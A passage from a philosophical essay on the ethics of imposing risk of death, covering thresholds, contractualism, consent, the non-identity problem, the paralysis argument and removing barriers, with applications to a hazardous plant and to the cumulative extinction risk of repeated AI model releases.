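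Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds by applying them to each victim rather than each act. They argue that rights belong to individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk of violating each person's rights. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so on this view you may shoot both, regardless of how many bullets you use. The defence is attractive because it gives a reason not to add the two risks together, namely that no one person bears both.

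According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a limit on the risk to which each person may be exposed has two weaknesses. First, it permits many risks just under the limit but forbids a single risk just over it. With a 5% limit, a firm could expose a thousand people to independent 4% risks of death, which would kill about 40 of them, but could not expose one person to a 6% risk. Second, the original problem returns when someone endangers the same person repeatedly. The company does this to its neighbours, each of whom faces a 1% risk in any one year, well within the limit. The risk is 4.9% over five years and 5.9% over six, so the company could run the plant indefinitely on annual permits but could never obtain a six-year permit.

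In *In Dubious Battle*, Seth Lazar rejects thresholds and fits the ethics of killing into a broader theory of decisions under uncertainty. The simplest such theory gives killing extra weight and then multiplies by the probability. If a death that the company causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent, the plant's 10 expected deaths a year count as 20, and the company may build only if the disease kills more than 20 people a year. The risks to the two skiers cause no conflict on this theory, because two shots that are each worth firing are also worth firing together. The constraint also applies in full to the plant, because the low probability reduces the expected deaths but not the extra weight on each, whereas a threshold of 5% would remove the constraint in any single year.

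Even someone who thinks that no number of lives saved could justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person can use this method. Suppose that saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill such a person is then always wrong, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one. The case of the man with the revolver is hard to explain with the standard form of the theory, in which the value of an outcome does not depend on how likely the alternatives were. His click therefore has the same value as the click of a gun that was never loaded.

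### What the company could say to each person

Both approaches add up risks or deaths, whereas contractualists ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of people a mild headache. A utilitarian would let Ann die if that prevented enough headaches. A contractualist compares the complaints one at a time and would save Ann, because no one person's headache is nearly as bad as her death.

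Risk divides contractualists because a complaint can be about someone's prospects or about what eventually happens to her. Johann Frick brought out the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of these:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does not work.
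- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot help 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

Ex post contractualists consider the complaint of the child who ends up worst off. With a million children, it is almost certain that Vaccine 2 will fail and at least one child will die, and that child's complaint will be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. They therefore choose Vaccine 1 over the other two. Ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by the improbability of the harm. No child has a strong complaint about a 0.1% risk, so they choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. But they choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because Vaccine 3 would mean certain death for the 1,000 named children.

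Frick argues for the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens afterwards, doctors who pick Vaccine 2 can tell each family that they did what was best for its child when they had to choose, which they could not tell any family if they had picked Vaccine 1.

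Rüger finds this argument appealing but thinks contractualists should resist it. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box of ordinary glass, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but splinter and leave the hostages slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will say you should spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the one. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him shoot at the one box. The only difference is that you cannot see who is inside, and that person will still die to spare 25 others a much smaller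 harm, which is what contractualists set out to prevent.

The ex post view faces a difficulty at least as serious. Residential driving saves many people a little time and kills a few. If the dead can object on the basis of what happened to them, it is hard to see how anyone could justify driving, or most public policy. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma, because once contractualists consider only people's prospects, their view is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

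Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two. Suikkanen proposes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that people may object both to the harm they eventually suffer and to the risk they have to live under. Bastian Steuwer argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* for discounting complaints by objective risk rather than estimated risk. That would probably protect the hostage in the ordinary box, since her danger does not depend on whether anyone can see her. But Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at the physical level, and he thinks that relying on them makes a moral theory less attractive.

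### When the neighbours are also the patients

Rüger's hostage case bears less on the plant case than it may seem to, because an accident would kill all of the neighbours together, so ignorance does not conceal an unlucky individual among them. On the ex ante view, the choice depends on how building the plant would change each person's prospects. In the original case, building would cut the yearly risk of each of the other 9,000 residents by 0.1 percentage points and raise each neighbour's by 0.9. Each neighbour's complaint against building is therefore nine times as strong as anyone else's complaint against not building, so the company should not build.

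The company should not build the plant until the disease kills more than 50 people a year, five times the plant's expected toll, because only then would the others gain more than each neighbour would lose. This argument does not rely on the difference between doing and allowing harm. Some of the resistance to the plant may therefore come from the unequal distribution of the risk rather than from the company's role in creating it.

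Suppose instead that the disease comes from a parasite in the neighbours' own wells and threatens nobody else. It still kills 10 people a year, but all of them are among the thousand neighbours, so each neighbour has a 1% risk of dying of it. The plant would replace that with a 1% risk of dying in an accident. Nobody's prospects change, and if the disease killed 11 people a year, the plant would improve everyone's prospects. Frick's reasoning about the vaccines then applies directly, and the company can tell each neighbour that building the plant was in her interest.

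An ex post contractualist might agree in this version. Rüger thinks ex post reasoning should consider how likely it is that anyone will end up with a serious complaint. In any year, the disease is almost certain to kill at least one neighbour, while the plant has a 99% chance of killing nobody. But an accident would leave a thousand families with that complaint at once, and it is not obvious how to compare the two risks.

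The constraint against doing harm is also much weaker here, even though an accident would still be a case of killing. The people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit, as with the child in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment.

### A fair system of risks

People usually accept dangers from others because others accept dangers from them. In 2003, Sven Ove Hansson built on this idea to propose that people may expose someone to a risk if, and only if, they do so within a fair system of taking risks in society from which she herself benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this principle. Under it, a driver may endanger a pedestrian if the pedestrian is also free to drive and benefits from living in a place with cars.

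The principle can permit a set of risks even when it would rule out each one alone. Suppose ten diseases each kill 11 people a year in the town, and each has a cure that only a dangerous plant can make. If all ten plants stand beside the same thousand people, those people bear all the accident risk for cures that benefit the whole town. But if each of the town's ten districts takes one plant, every resident exchanges a 1.1% yearly risk of dying of disease for a 1% yearly risk of dying in an accident. Each district then has a reason to accept its plant, provided that the other nine take theirs.

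This proviso makes Hansson's principle demanding, since the company would have to point to an existing system. Its weak point is that someone has to decide where the system begins and ends. A firm wanting to build a single plant could claim that its neighbours already benefit from modern industry as a whole, and the principle would then permit almost any risk. The principle is more useful if the advantage has to come from risks of a similar kind, but Hansson's formula does not require this.

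### Asking for consent

Even if the plant is good for every neighbour, one of them might not want it. A surgeon must not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would help her, so it is natural to think that the company should ask the neighbours for their consent.

Informed consent works in medicine because a patient can stop an operation by refusing it. Häggström, drawing on later work by Hansson, explains why this does not extend easily to large projects. If everyone at risk has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, and the technological progress that has made people richer would come to a halt. If they have anything less than a veto, individuals cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call the arrangement informed consent. A company may be able to ease this dilemma by paying a reluctant neighbour to move, but if an AI developer's product endangers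 everyone, people who refuse the risk have no safe place to go.

Häggström concludes that the leading AI companies need democratic consent instead. He has in mind elections in which the campaigns centre on the risks of AI and the voters are well informed. Writing in August 2025, he saw neither condition met. A vote is a poor substitute for consent in the original plant case, since the 9,000 residents who gain could outvote the 1,000 who lose. It is a better substitute when the voters bear the risk themselves, as they would with a catastrophe that killed everyone, though a national election would still leave out most of the people in danger.

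In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, questioned the demand for permission. He pointed out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electric power or cars, and argued that now the public has seen what AI can do, one may equally ask what right anyone has to take it away. Societies have indeed seldom required consent to new technology. But the inventors of the printing press did not think it might kill everyone, and although proceeding without consent was tolerable for local and reversible dangers, it need not be tolerable for a danger of that kind.

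### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

In the same essay, Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, explaining that a Faust parameter measures how much risk someone would accept, not how much there is. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, which he also put at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play such a role in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

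Häggström uses the Faust parameter somewhat differently, as the level of extinction risk above which a person would want to halt AI development. He agrees that some risks are too small to object to, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. He doesn't state his own limit but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well above 10%. He admits that this estimate is open to dispute, but argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Bostrom's calculation for people now alive allows much higher risks than Aaronson's 2%.

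A Faust parameter expresses one person's attitude to risk, but the gamble it describes would risk everybody's life. Philosophers disagree about how much other people's attitudes should count in such choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues that anyone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk when assessing the effects on her. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to be more cautious on someone's behalf than she would be herself. On either view, Aaronson may not apply his 2% to people who would accept much less, and he does not claim that he may.

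Häggström also warns against applying any such limit to one release at a time. If a 2% chance of catastrophe is acceptable for GPT-5, which was unreleased when he wrote, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he observes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. By the same calculation as for the two skiers, if each release carries an independent risk of 2%, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk for all 35 down to 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

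Aaboodi, Borer and Enoch's defence of thresholds does not help here, because every release endangers the same eight billion people. It also would not be enough for each company to track its own total. If five companies made seven releases each, each company would impose a combined risk of about 13%, but the total risk from all five would still be 51%.

Assuming independence probably makes these totals too high for a given risk per release. Much of the danger may depend on a few facts that nobody yet knows, such as how hard it is to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. If those facts are favourable, most releases are safe, and each one that passes without disaster is some evidence that the next will too. In the extreme case, where a single unknown fact determines whether all 35 models are safe, the total risk stays at 2%. But newer models are usually more capable, so a good record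 with weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones, and the risk per release may rise.

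## People who do not yet exist and effects nobody can foresee

Someone living near the site can compare her prospects with and without the plant, but someone born there two centuries later may be unable to, because she might never have existed if the company had decided differently. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how hard it is to explain what complaint such people could have against those who endangered them. A newer argument also starts from the fact that decisions affect who is born, but it leads to the conclusion that the constraint against doing harm covers so many future people that it forbids almost everything anyone does.

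### Parfit's Risky Policy

Parfit imagined a community choosing between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. One, the Risky Policy, gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next hundred years, but it requires burying nuclear waste in a place where earthquakes are impossible for the next few centuries but could happen later. The community chooses it. Much later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people contract a disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40, though their lives are still well worth living.

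Most people think that the community wronged the victims. The argument that it did not runs as follows:

1. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm.
2. An energy policy affects where people live and work, and therefore who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, nobody is alive who would also have existed under the other policy.
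3. Each victim could therefore have had either a life that ended at 40 or no life at all.
4. A life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than never existing.
5. An act harms someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The Risky Policy therefore harmed none of the people whom the radiation killed. If an act can be wrong only by being bad for someone, the community did nothing wrong. This is the non-identity problem. Parfit thought the community had acted wrongly, but that moral philosophy still lacked a principle to explain why.

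### Looking for the wrong

Parfit proposed that if the same number of people will live whatever we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The Risky Policy led to people who died at 40, while the safer policy would have led to different people who lived to, say, 80. By this principle, the Risky Policy had the worse outcome even though it was worse for nobody.

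Parfit supported this with a choice between two medical programmes. One would treat 1,000 pregnant women whose children would otherwise be born with a disability. The other would advise 1,000 women to wait two months before conceiving, so that each would have a different child, one without the disability. Only the first programme would benefit particular children, but Parfit thought the two were equally worthwhile.

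The principle works well when the same number of people would exist in either outcome, but policies usually affect how many people are born as well as who they are. The obvious extension, preferring whichever outcome contains more total well-being, implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The principle may also be too weak to create an obligation. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* (2019) that even if a safer future would be better, the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that people are required to bring it about. And because the principle only ranks outcomes, it counts deaths from buried waste the same as deaths from a natural source of radiation, so it cannot support a constraint against doing harm.

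Those who want to keep the constraint must explain how the community wronged the victims. James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate a person's rights without making him worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal wrongs him even though it saves his life. Similarly, the victims of the Risky Policy could have a right not to be killed by other people's waste, even though they owe their existence to the policy.

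Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, because victims who were glad to be alive and knew that they existed because of the policy might waive their right. But people can be glad about an outcome without waiving a right. The man who was refused a ticket could be delighted to have missed the flight and still want an apology from the airline. A deeper difficulty is that the airline could have respected the man's right by selling him the ticket, while the community could never have given its victims both life and safety. Woodward's defenders can compare adopting the policy to making a promise that one knows one will have to break. Sometimes the best way to respect the right to have a promise kept is not to make the promise.

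Elizabeth Harman (2004) instead rejects the comparative definition of harm. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* she argues that causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms them, even if they would otherwise not have existed. The radiation does this, but in a sense every parent does too, since every child will suffer some pain. Harman answers that the benefits of a life cannot justify the harms in it if some alternative would have provided similar benefits without the harms. The safer policy was such an alternative, whereas ordinary parents have none. This seems to give the right results, but the alternative benefits would have gone to different people, so Harman needs the kind of comparison between populations that is explicit in Parfit's principle.

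The disease in Parfit's case is also awkward for her, because it causes no pain and the natural explanation of why dying at 40 is bad is that the person misses the years she would otherwise have had. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) tries to combine the strengths of both approaches. On her hybrid account, a person is in a harmed condition if she suffers something bad in itself, such as pain, or has lost well-being that she had earlier. Someone who was healthy last year and is dying this year has suffered such a loss, whether or not she would have existed under another policy. Behaviour counts as harming if it makes a difference to a harmed condition or contributes causally to one. The community's waste contributed causally to its victims' condition, so on this view the community harmed them.

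A sudden, painless death remains a difficult case, because comparing someone's well-being before and after it requires assigning a level of well-being to the dead. But most real victims of radiation would fall ill before dying. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) also observe in *The Paralysis Argument* that the comparative definition of harm appeals mainly to consequentialists. Philosophers who believe in constraints tend to doubt it anyway, so they may lose little by giving it up to escape Parfit's argument.

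David Boonin accepts the conclusion, which is the least popular option. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), he argues that the premises are more credible than any of the proposals for rejecting them, and that the conclusion is less absurd than it first appears. An advantage of his view is that it doesn't invent a new kind of harm to save an intuition. But a community that accepted it could bury lethal waste to make its electricity slightly cheaper and owe no justification to the people who died from it. I think this is better evidence against the comparative definition of harm than for the policy, and many philosophers agree.

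### A hazard left for later generations

Suppose a state that no longer exists buried the waste, and the community must decide whether to dig it up. Digging would raise taxes, create jobs and move thousands of workers around the country, so it too would change who is born. If the community leaves the waste alone and an earthquake releases it four centuries later, the people who die will owe their existence to that decision, so they will be no worse off than if the community had dug it up.

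The non-identity problem therefore gives no reason to treat a created risk more leniently than a neglected one, or the reverse. The replies to it do differ on this point. Parfit's principle condemns burying the waste and leaving it there equally, if the same deaths follow. Woodward's rights and Unruh's causal contribution allow a distinction, because the community that buries the waste starts the process that kills people, while the community that inherits it only fails to stop that process. (A community that buried the waste itself and could still remove it is harder to classify. *Letting Climate Change* treats such cases as a non-standard kind of allowing harm.)

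The difficulty is also smaller when the harm would come sooner after the decision. Suppose the plant's thousand neighbours are spread evenly between the ages of 0 and 80, and nobody moves in or out. An accident ten years after the company's decision would kill about 875 people who were alive when it decided and 125 who were not. After 50 years the figures would be 375 and 625. Some of those 625 might have been born even without the plant, since its effects take time to spread through a population. A developer whose AI system might cause a catastrophe within a decade is therefore in a different position from Parfit's community, because nearly everyone at risk already exists and can compare their prospects with and without the system.

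### The paralysis argument

If small changes in timing affect who is born, everyday acts do too. A woman who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will grow up, drive, delay other people and perhaps have children of her own. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three accidents in a thousand are fatal. At that rate, about one driver in a hundred is eventually involved in a fatal accident. The shopping trip will therefore lead to some deaths in the future and prevent others by replacing some drivers who would have killed people.

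Southan's *Summary* of the paper sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

- Doing harm is morally worse than allowing equal harm.
- Doing a harm counts for more than providing an equal benefit.
- Providing a benefit does not count for more than allowing an equal benefit to occur.
- The unforeseeable effects of an act matter far more in total than its foreseeable ones.
- Nobody has reason to expect that the unforeseeable effects of an everyday act will do much more good than harm.
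- A person who stays still only allows the future to happen.

Suppose the shopping trip has unforeseeable benefits and harms with an expected size of 100 each, and that staying at home would leave the world with the same totals. Let the harm weight, k, be how many times more a harm one does counts than an equal benefit one gives. If k is 2, driving scores 100 − 2 × 100, or −100. Staying at home scores 100 − 100, or 0, because harms that one merely allows get no extra weight. The groceries might add only 1 to the score for driving. In general, an act would need a foreseeable benefit of at least 100 × (k − 1) to score as well as staying at home, and the 100 grows with every century that the effects continue. This reasoning implies that one should do as little as possible.

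MacAskill and Mogensen offer this advice as a reason to doubt the assumptions about harm behind it, not as something anyone should follow. To show that the constraint against doing harm does imply it, they describe a sealed box containing two enchanted dice. Nobody knows how many sides the dice have or what numbers are on them. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. A total below the average will save someone's life, and any other total will kill someone. Believers in the constraint would presumably refuse to shake the box, but driving to the shops seems to be much the same gamble on a larger scale.

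The argument needs the assumption about benefits. If providing a benefit counted for more than allowing one, by the same factor as with harms, the extra weights would cancel and driving would score no worse than staying still. The paper counters this weighting with a case in which you have the last vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the other person save the five, which would be hard to explain if saving a life yourself counted for much more than letting someone else save one.

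### Butterflies and hermits

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already reached a similar result from chaos theory, according to which a butterfly's wings can set off a distant tornado. Even a hermit who tends his garden and otherwise stays in bed moves far more air than a butterfly, millions of times over. By staying alive, he will almost certainly kill some people and save about as many others. Anyone who thinks it wrong to cut up one person to save two presumably must think so even if she is one of the two. So if staying alive kills N people and saves N others, the fact that it also saves oneself does not justify it. On this argument, the hermit must let himself waste away or, on some versions of the constraint against killing, kill himself.

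Nye supposes that someone who earned as much as possible and gave it to charity might save hundreds or thousands of people, but he expects the butterfly effects of even such a generous life to kill many more over the whole of history. He concludes that there is no constraint against doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is a distraction, because the timing of conceptions is enough to produce the effects, and some chaotic systems absorb small disturbances fairly well. But the two versions of the argument share moral premises, and most replies apply to both.

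### Trying to limit the constraint

The simplest response is to ignore effects that nobody can foresee. James Lenman holds that agents should ordinarily not regard such effects as of moral concern. But this view needs a definition of "unforeseeable". If it means any outcome below a certain probability, then someone who is permitted to press a button with a tiny chance of killing one stranger is still permitted to press it after learning that it has the same chance of killing a million, which is hard to accept. We can also foresee that somebody will die because of the shopping trip, even though we cannot foresee who.

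Another option is to limit the constraint to intended harm. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a post on the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's blog, raises this possibility, since shoppers do not intend anyone's death or use it as a means. Nye objects with a case in which five people are dying of organ failure, and you can save them either by taking one healthy person's organs or by driving over four people trapped on the road to the pharmacy. If the constraint covered only intended harm, you would have to kill the four. Nye makes the same point about anonymous victims. He argues that if you could save five people only by shooting one person or by sending killing machines after four strangers picked from a database of everyone on earth, it would be ridiculous to choose the machines because you did not know whom they would kill.

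The blog post ends by suggesting, more sceptically, that people object to doing harm mostly when the victim is vivid to them. Distant statistical victims are not vivid, which would explain why the paralysis argument seems absurd. If so, the intuitions behind the constraint against doing harm are doubtful in nearby cases too, because vividness is a poor reason for counting one death more than another.

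One could also argue that the chain from the supermarket to a death two centuries later is too complicated to count as doing harm. On Woollard's account, a person does harm only if every link is a suitable kind of fact, and with millions of links it seems likely that some will not be. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a stage magician who has a box full of mysterious machinery. He knows only that if you press the button, millions of mechanisms will turn and the person in the middle of the front row will die. You would surely kill her by pressing it. The example shows that complexity alone is no excuse. But pressing the button takes her from safety to certain death, whereas a shopping trip does not do that to any particular person.

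MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the harms in question mostly fall outside Parfit's argument. If an act harms only people whom it makes worse off than they would otherwise have been, it cannot harm those who owe worthwhile lives to it, and after long enough everybody will owe their existence to it. But the pedestrian whom an extra driver runs over would usually have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before an everyday act affects only people whom it brought into existence, and by then the number of deaths could be very large.

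Finally, a person who lies motionless may still be doing something. On Bennett's test, she brings about any result that depends on her keeping still, and that includes the exact future that follows. MacAskill and Mogensen answer, though they admit to being unsure, that she might bring about that whole history without bringing about any single event in it, since each individual death might have happened however she behaved. Unruh notes that a defender of the constraint gains little if they are wrong. If every option involves doing harm, one should presumably choose the option that does the least, and that could take over one's life as thoroughly as paralysis.

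### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen think the best escape is to deliberately try to benefit the distant future. Under the constraint, a large enough benefit can justify a harm. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic might do enough good to outweigh the unforeseeable harms, even when those harms are given extra weight. If her work adds an expected benefit of 500 to the 100 she would produce anyway, subtracting the weighted harms of 200 leaves 400, so she may act.

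A non-consequentialist who takes this way out must accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", as the two philosophers put it. A trip to the cinema, for example, would need to make her better at preventing pandemics. She could also no longer reject consequentialism for demanding too much, as people often do. This doesn't trouble the two philosophers, who never saw much merit in that objection.

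It is doubtful that the escape works even if we accept this drawback. If humanity survives because of her, she also contributes to everything that later people suffer. Suppose her work leads to extra benefits of 500 and extra harms of 300. With k at 2, the extra harms count as 600, so her work makes her score worse. Making the future longer does not help, because the benefits must be more than k times the harms, and a longer future may well have the same ratio. If a defender of the constraint believes that human lives contain far more good than harm, the unforeseeable effects of a shopping trip might pass the same test, provided they include bringing more or happier people into the world. The same question arises about having children, which most believers in the constraint consider permissible, although every child goes on to suffer and to cause harm.

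### Whether anyone's risk rises

Unruh offers a less demanding reply, which begins with the example of a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. Ann endangers the drivers below if she puts a rock there that is likely to fall, whereas she allows the danger to continue if she finds the rock already there and leaves it. If she instead swaps that rock for an identical one, the new rock is just as likely to fall, but at a different moment, so it will probably hit a different driver. If it does, Ann has done harm. But until it falls, no driver is in more danger than before the swap.

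Unruh (2023) thinks that everyday acts are like swapping the rock. For anyone who will be alive in 200 years, a shopping trip today is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so it does not raise that person's risk. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh explores the view that if an act raises nobody's ex ante risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, k in the earlier figures falls to 1 for such acts. Driving to the supermarket then scores 100 − 100, the same as staying still, so the choice depends on the benefit of getting groceries.

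Another of her cases supports this. An officer running a mass vaccination can use either of two stores of vaccine with the same share of contaminated vials. The officer picks the store that involves less paperwork. Different people fall ill than if she had picked the other store, but each person's risk was the same either way, and she does not seem to have done anything wrong. She might owe the sick some compensation, but that is a separate question from whether she was permitted to choose that store.

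The main objection comes from an example that MacAskill and Mogensen adapt from Kamm. A town is thinking of buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance would improve every resident's chance of survival. Buying it still seems wrong, for the same reason that it would be wrong for a human driver to run over one person to save five. So an act can apparently violate the constraint even when it improves everyone's prospects.

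Unruh answers that one should consider each kind of harm separately rather than a person's overall chances. The ambulance raises every resident's risk of being run over, even though it lowers their risk of dying untreated. Unruh compares the ambulance to a product that raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount. The company that sells the product still exposes its customers to a new danger of the first cancer, so the constraint applies.

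This reply depends on how finely one sorts harms. If dying under an ambulance and dying because none came both count as early deaths, the ambulance reduces the risk of that harm and Unruh would have to allow it. She needs a reason for sorting harms as she does, and she cannot get one from the ambulance case alone. The shopping trip doesn't raise this problem, because nobody has any evidence that its unforeseeable effects will raise the risk of one kind of harm more than they lower it, however finely one divides the kinds. Her reply to the paralysis argument therefore seems sound even if her treatment of the ambulance is not.

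### Risks that people can foresee

The same reasoning does not excuse the plant. Its builders know that it will expose the neighbours to a new danger of poisonous gas, and it is not equally likely to protect them from gas. It also raises their overall risk of death tenfold. Even in the version where a parasite in the neighbours' own wells already gives each of them a 1% risk, the constraint would still apply on Unruh's view, because the plant replaces one kind of danger with another. Someone who judges only by each neighbour's overall prospects would disagree, so in this version the way harms are sorted changes the verdict.

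It makes no difference that the builders cannot name the victims. Unruh imagines someone who can tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous at some point. That person has a strong reason not to do it, despite having no idea who will drink the water or when. Parfit's community is in the same position. Whoever lives near the buried waste in 400 years will face a danger that people living there would not have faced under the safer policy. The constraint can apply to these victims too, given an account of harm, such as Unruh's, that does not require them to have existed anyway.

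Building the plant will also change who meets whom in the town and which children are born, and these changes will lead to other deaths and rescues over the centuries. On Unruh's view, these effects count equally on both sides and so cancel out, but the ten deaths a year that the company can foresee keep their extra weight.

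## Harm that passes through other people's choices

So far, the plant's gas could kill the neighbours without anyone's help. Suppose instead that the gas can escape only if somebody opens a sealed valve, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a saboteur breaks in and opens it. The expected toll is still 10 deaths a year, but the deaths now depend on someone removing a barrier and on that person choosing to kill. Philosophers have mostly discussed barriers and choices separately, and it is easier to begin with barriers.

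### Removing a barrier

Two of the standard cases come from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). In Burning Building, a man jumps from the top of a burning tower. A firefighter has put a free-standing net below, but the jumper's enemy pulls it away and the jumper dies. In Impoverished Village, you learn that your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give away a tenth of your income, which would save lives in a remote village. You ring him and stop the payment. In a third case, Gallows, an innocent man is standing on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck when someone pulls the lever.

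In each case somebody takes away what would have kept another person alive, without touching him. Yet most people would say that the enemy and the hangman kill, while you only let the villagers die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four treatments of such cases:

- Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm comes about through something the person did.
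- Samuel Rickless, following Foot, counts every removal as allowing harm, because the person only lets an existing process continue.
- McMahan and Woollard count some removals as doing harm and others as allowing it.
- Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland say that removing a barrier is neither.

Impoverished Village is a problem for Quinn and Bennett, since their view implies that you kill the villagers by keeping your own money. The other two cases are a problem for Rickless. He answers that Gallows involves no barrier of the relevant kind. Nothing threatened the man until the hangman pulled the lever, so the hangman started a new process. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that the trigger in many guns works by releasing a catch. Rickless therefore needs some answer like this, because shooting people is not a way of letting them die.

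Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment about Burning Building. If a firefighter moves the net from under one person to catch five others, he seems merely to allow the one death. But this version is a poor test of this claim, because it not only removes the malice but also adds a very good reason for moving the net. A passer-by who took the net for his garden would bear the jumper no malice but would still seem to have killed him.

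On McMahan's account, a person who removes a barrier merely allows the resulting harm if she provided the barrier and it either needs more from her or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise she does harm. You allow the deaths in the village because you had provided the money and it had not yet helped anyone, while the enemy kills because he had not provided the net. A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others allows a death, because the machine, though already working, needs continued support. McMahan also accepts that one person can act on behalf of another, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the first one's net.

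The test gives a strange result in Gallows if the hangman owns the trapdoor. He has then provided the man's support, which lasts only as long as he lets it be used, so the test seems to imply that he merely allows a death by pulling the lever.

Woollard's mixed view depends more on ownership. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019), a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car will stop it unless Bob drives the car away. In her view, Bob does harm if the car is Victor's but allows harm if it is Bob's own. The case with Victor's car is an exception to her rule about absences, because people take it for granted that others will leave their property alone.

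In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) replies that Bob enables harm in both versions. He argues that taking Victor's car is worse only because it also violates Victor's property rights and because leaving the car there would have burdened Bob less. Barry has a point, since some cases of allowing harm are also much worse than others but still belong to the same category.

### What an enabler must give up

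Barry and Øverland hold that a person enables harm when she is relevant to it because of something she did, but no complete causal process runs from her action to the victim. If she pushes a cart down a hill and it injures someone, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm. If a rock under the wheel is holding the cart still and she removes the rock, they think she does harm, because she releases energy stored in the cart.

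Woollard doubts that energy is the deciding factor. An online payment or a new law can be part of an unbroken sequence even though neither physically pushes anything. Barry and Øverland did not intend their analysis to cover cases like these, which limits its use for software.

Barry and Øverland then argue that a person must be prepared to give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it. Their reason is that people who do or enable harm usually "give rise to cost", meaning that someone suffers because of their presence or conduct. The victim can say that he would have been fine if they had not been around, which he cannot say of a bystander who failed to help. Barry and Øverland require less of enablers than of doers because they think enablers have less control over whether they give rise to cost.

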